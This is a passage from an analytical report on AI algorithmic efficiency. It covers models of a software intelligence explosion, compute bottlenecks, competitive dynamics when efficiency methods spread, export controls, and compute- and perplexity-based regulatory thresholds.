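These estimates are less independent than they look, because several rely on the same few measurements of efficiency. Forethought's median also depends heavily on judgment. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, and adjust it in five steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because efficient training also produces more capable models.
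- They raise it to 4 to include improvements in post-training.
- They cut it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing in their scenario.
- They cut it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger hardware.
- They cut it to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

Without the two upward adjustments, the same steps give an r of about 0.4. The result therefore depends on how much more useful a smarter AI researcher is than an extra copy of the old one. Forethought estimates this from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

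Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI has fully automated AI research and compute has stopped growing. They find about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year. Much of this speedup comes from the initial jump in research labor, which they expect to make software progress about eight times faster, rather than from the feedback afterward.

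In one variant, developers must also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, because runs that take months would otherwise limit how quickly software can improve. The variant assumes that training time must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of efficiency that could have made the model stronger. By a rough estimate, the pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of every five.

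Accounting for retraining hardly changes the forecast. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is 57% with retraining included and 56% without it. Retraining slows the acceleration, but it also makes any later slowdown milder, because developers can let training runs get longer again.

Tadepalli adds a second requirement. AI systems must get cheaper to run, so that a developer can afford more of them, and must also learn to do more kinds of research, or the remaining human work will hold back the rest. Both happen fast enough in 49% of simulations, although Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Of the two, the efficiency of running models is the more likely bottleneck. A faster training method adds no AI researchers unless the developer uses it to train a model that is better or cheaper to run.

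### Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

AI systems could supply a great deal of research labor, but they would still need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labor and compute can replace each other in AI research. They used a total of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

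Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response, and found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A value above 1 means labor can make up for a shortage of compute. A software explosion would then be possible if r is above 1.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. As the best models grow, an experiment that resembles them needs more compute, so the cost of each experiment rose even as chips got cheaper. This change gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, f falls toward zero as labor becomes plentiful, and the feedback dies out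 even if r is high.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report on how OpenAI split its compute between research and training, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the growing amount of compute that useful experiments need.

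If a developer uses an efficiency gain to train a larger frontier model, near-frontier experiments grow in step, so it can run no more of them than before. Eth and Davidson note that an experiment of a fixed size does need less compute. If a model like GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments at that scale. But they concede that researchers might learn little from such experiments about a far larger model.

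They also expect AI researchers to learn more from each experiment by catching bugs before it starts, stopping it once the answer is clear, and predicting the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, if small runs let researchers do a thousand times as many useful experiments, progress speeds up but the condition for an explosion does not change. To change it, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

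### Did larger training runs produce the progress?

Epoch AI's Anson Ho argues that most of these estimates of r credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. As the comparison of transformers and LSTMs suggested, measured efficiency can rise with the size of runs, even without new discoveries. If he is right, the true r is lower than the estimates, and the gains from larger runs will stop once compute stops growing.

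Using Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, Tadepalli puts efficiency gains that do not depend on scale at only about 9% a year. Dividing that by the same growth in research staff gives an r of about 0.1, far too low for any lead to grow. But the experiments left out better data and post-training, so 0.1 is more an extreme case than an estimate.

Ho also makes a correction in the opposite direction. Some estimates of r assume that efficiency triples each year, but Ho's best guess is now that it grows tenfold. With the same growth in research input, that would roughly double r. Ho is unsure how the two corrections balance and doesn't rule out an explosion, but now thinks one is less likely than before.

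There are several replies to the objection:

- Data may be a way around the bottleneck. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. AI systems might keep improving data and practice problems even with a fixed number of chips.
- Researchers might find new methods that work well at the current scale. Ho doubts that this is easy, since people would probably have found such methods already, but a very large number of capable AI researchers might succeed.
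- Developers may have found methods that favor large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that nobody had a reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than anyone had. If so, the past pattern reflects what researchers were looking for, and they could search for different methods once compute stopped growing.

Forethought had already partly allowed for this problem when it cut r from 3 to 1.7. However, it based that cut on a comparison of two estimates for image recognition, and Gundlach and colleagues' results would suggest a much larger cut. The objection therefore weakens the case that r is above 1 but doesn't show that r is below 1.

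### A small saving found by an AI system

A 1% saving has the same effect on later progress whether an AI system or an engineer finds it. If a developer puts the saved compute into its next model, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the model gains about 0.065 index points and research effort rises by 0.56%. With Forethought's median values, the extra effort speeds up software progress by about 0.17%, but further improvements also become harder to find, which slows progress by 0.25%. The developer stays ahead of where it would have been without the saving, but its software improves slightly more slowly, so its 1% lead falls to about 0.83% by the time efficiency has grown tenfold.

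Other published values of r reverse this result. If r is 3.6, the lead grows when f is above 0.28, which is well below the estimate of 0.56. If r is 0.4, f would have to be above 2.5 for the lead to grow. The net effect of a single saving on the pace of progress is a small fraction of a percent in either direction, which is too small to detect.

The kind of saving also matters. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making code run faster. But some of this work can yield only limited gains. DeepSeek's chips ran at just under 30% of their peak speed, so faster code alone could make the same training run little more than three times as efficient. Using AI to speed up code would therefore accelerate progress only briefly, unless AI systems also improved the parts of training that had become the bottleneck.

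A system such as AlphaEvolve could matter more as a research tool than for any single discovery it makes. In the model, a tool that makes researchers permanently 1% more productive eventually leaves efficiency 1.2% higher than it would have been without the tool, even if f is 0. If f is 0.56, the gain is about 3.7%. This lead does not fade, because the tool also helps with every later, harder idea. AlphaEvolve's speed-up of kernel optimization is this type of gain, but only for one narrow part of research.

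Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the feedback directly, using randomized trials of how much more productive researchers become when they have a more capable model. Developers already have the models and staff needed to run these trials.

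## Who benefits when an efficiency method spreads?

Developers rarely keep an efficiency method to themselves for good. They publish some methods, and others spread when details leak, employees change jobs or a rival has the same idea. Once a method spreads, the developer that found it can still train better models than before, but its competitors can too.

### The leader gets there first and moves on

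Pilz and colleagues model this with three kinds of developer: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic with very little. They initially assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves.

They then imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. The large investor can after one round of improvements, the mid-sized company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has a much better model.

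In Amodei's hypothetical curve, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to the share of coding tasks a model solves. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each training run and a follower spends $10 million. Each new method triples efficiency for both, and Capability X requires a model that solves 65% of coding tasks.

| Shared gains so far | Leader's effective compute, at original prices | Leader's score | Follower's effective compute, at original prices | Follower's score |
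|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 60% | $10 million | 40% |
| 1 | $300 million | 70% | $30 million | 50% |
| 2 | $900 million | 79% | $90 million | 59% |
| 3 | $2.7 billion | 89% | $270 million | 69% |

The leader reaches Capability X after one gain and the follower after three. The gap stays at 20 points because each gain adds about 9.5 points to both scores. If efficiency triples every year, the follower matches the leader's original model after 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3), but it never matches the leader's current one. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the follower is one year behind.

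### What a secret method is worth

If only the leader has a method that triples efficiency, its advantage grows from 20 points to about 30, then returns to 20 when the follower adopts the method. If only the follower has it, the gap narrows to about 10 points, then returns to 20 when the leader adopts it. A follower that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, therefore gives up an advantage over richer rivals.

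Suppose the two developers divide a $400 million market in proportion to their effective compute, and neither changes its budget. If only the leader has the method, its market share rises from 91% to 97%, worth about $23 million a year; if only the follower has it, its share rises from 9% to 23%, worth about $56 million. Either gain disappears once the rival has the method too. Customers then get better models for the same money, and the developers gain only if better models make the market bigger, in which case the leader gets 91% of the growth.

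In practice, leaders have kept more of their methods secret over time and raised their budgets, and both trends widen the gap in the table. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

### When the lead narrows

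A performance ceiling helps the follower catch up. In the example, the leader nears 100% after four gains and can hardly improve further, so its lead falls to 12 points after the fifth gain, 3 after the sixth and zero after the seventh. Programs that read handwritten digits neared their ceiling in the early 2000s, when their accuracy passed 99%. A leader may still keep its customers if it has built its model into products they already use. In fields such as financial trading, even a very small advantage can be worth a lot.

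Diminishing returns can have a similar effect without a ceiling. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer with ten times as much effective compute as a rival always has 30% less reducible error. But when both developers become three times as efficient, their reducible errors and the absolute difference between them all shrink by 16%. Whether customers notice depends on how error affects usefulness.

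Distillation breaks the assumption that developers can use only what they train themselves. It lets a follower cheaply approach the leader's current model, but not overtake it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If a leader releases its model's parameters, a follower can use the model without training a copy.

The gap also narrows if a method works better in small runs. If it triples the follower's efficiency but multiplies the leader's by only 1.5, the 20-point gap falls to 14. The transformer's advantage over older designs instead grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A method that followed this pattern and tripled the follower's efficiency would multiply the leader's by about 7, widening the gap to nearly 28 points.

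### Do efficient Chinese models weaken the case for export controls?

Amodei wrote his January 2025 essay for people who thought DeepSeek had made US controls on chip sales to China pointless. He drew the opposite conclusion, in four steps:

- An efficient method makes every chip more productive, so a country with more chips keeps its advantage once both sides have the method.
- Better models are so valuable that companies will keep increasing their spending. Amodei expected AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything to take millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027.
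- China can smuggle chips worth $1 billion, but it would struggle to hide purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion.
- Well-enforced controls therefore determine whether China can build such a system at about the same time as the United States.

Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's success showed the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, and he guessed that a major US company had only two to three times as many. On his hypothetical curve, a gap of that size lowers a model's score by 6 to 10 points, whereas a hundredfold gap would lower it by 40.

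In their RAND commentary, Lin and Heim reject critics' claim that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient. They argue that if scarcity were good for innovation, startups with few chips would lead the industry. They add that scarcity limits experiments, and that DeepSeek's founder called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800 chips, which performed as well as restricted chips and which the US did not ban until October 2023.

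Scarcity probably encourages efficiency, as Magic's experience suggests. But export controls would backfire only if scarcity produced methods that more than made up for the difference in chips, and if American companies couldn't copy those methods. A company with a tenth as many chips as its American competitors would need a tenfold gain in efficiency, kept secret from them, just to match their effective compute.

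The access effect is a stronger objection, because efficiency gains will eventually defeat the controls if the goal is to keep China from ever reaching a particular military capability. A tenfold shortage of compute delays a given capability by 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year, or by one year if it grows tenfold a year. Distillation could shorten the delay. In his essay, Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek used it.

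Amodei responds that even a temporary lead might become permanent, because AI systems can help build better ones. This would require AI to speed up research enough to widen a lead, and it is unclear from current estimates whether it does. Efficiency therefore strengthens the case for controls meant to preserve a lead, but weakens it if the aim is to keep others from reaching a fixed capability.

### Laws that count training compute

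Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A company can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities do not present such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Its power to enforce the rules with fines began on August 2, 2026, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

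California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, set a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It applied its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that does not weaken as training becomes more efficient.

Pilz and colleagues identify GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Less than two years later, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4 with 2.9×10^24 FLOP, under a third of that threshold. By 2026, Magic needed about a sixth of it to beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text.

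A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year. If efficiency triples annually, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to cover the same level of capability. After four years it would be about 1.2×10^23 FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a training run of that size costs about $240,000, so the law would cover many small companies and some universities.

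If lawmakers want to cover only the most advanced models, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP should rise. Cheaper chips and larger budgets push more models past it every year, including many that are well behind the frontier. The Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art, which suggests the threshold is meant to track the frontier rather than a fixed capability.

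Efficient post-training creates another gap. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In Epoch AI's example, reasoning training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but uses only a tenth as much compute as the original run. A company could therefore add it to another developer's model and stay well below the limit.

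Some specialized models may never come close to a threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. They still favor oversight of the largest compute users, because the most capable general models will probably be the first to show most dangerous abilities. That leaves time to prepare defenses before smaller developers catch up. In the two-developer example, they take two years to catch up if efficiency triples annually.

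### A limit on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed direct limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

The proposal would measure progress by perplexity, another way of expressing a model's error in predicting text. An error of 0.76, for example, is a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.1. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that the proposal does not specify that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain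 in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, interprets it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because it accounts for efficiency gains. Under the scaling law, error depends on effective compute, which is training compute times the efficiency multiplier. A limit on error therefore also limits effective compute, so when efficiency doubles, the largest permitted run halves. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. The table shows which improvements each kind of rule would count.

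| Improvement | Compute threshold | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better pre-training algorithms or data, same number of operations | No | Yes |
| Faster chips or code, used for a larger pre-training run | Yes | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Longer reasoning before each answer | No | No |

A developer at the limit would have no reason to reinvest a compute saving in pre-training. It could train a smaller model to the same error and use the freed chips for reinforcement learning or serving users. This is the basis of Kaplan's objection that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning.

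In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. About half the pace of progress would therefore remain under a limit (95% interval 35% to 75%).

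Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to closed models or to a world with a limit in force. Developers that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else, so the remaining progress could be faster than he estimates. They could also cheat. Ivanov's extreme example is a model built to avoid the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

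For the companies involved, a perplexity limit would work like the performance ceiling in Pilz and colleagues' model. Suppose regulators set it at the leader's current level. The leader has to stop improving its pre-training, while a follower with a tenth of the effective compute can reach the same level in 2.1 years without raising its budget, if efficiency triples every year. If the follower has not agreed to the limit, it can then overtake the leader. Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly to keep cautious companies from falling behind in this way. But the longer a limit stays in place, the more developers will be able to afford a run that exceeds it, and the agreement will have to cover them too.
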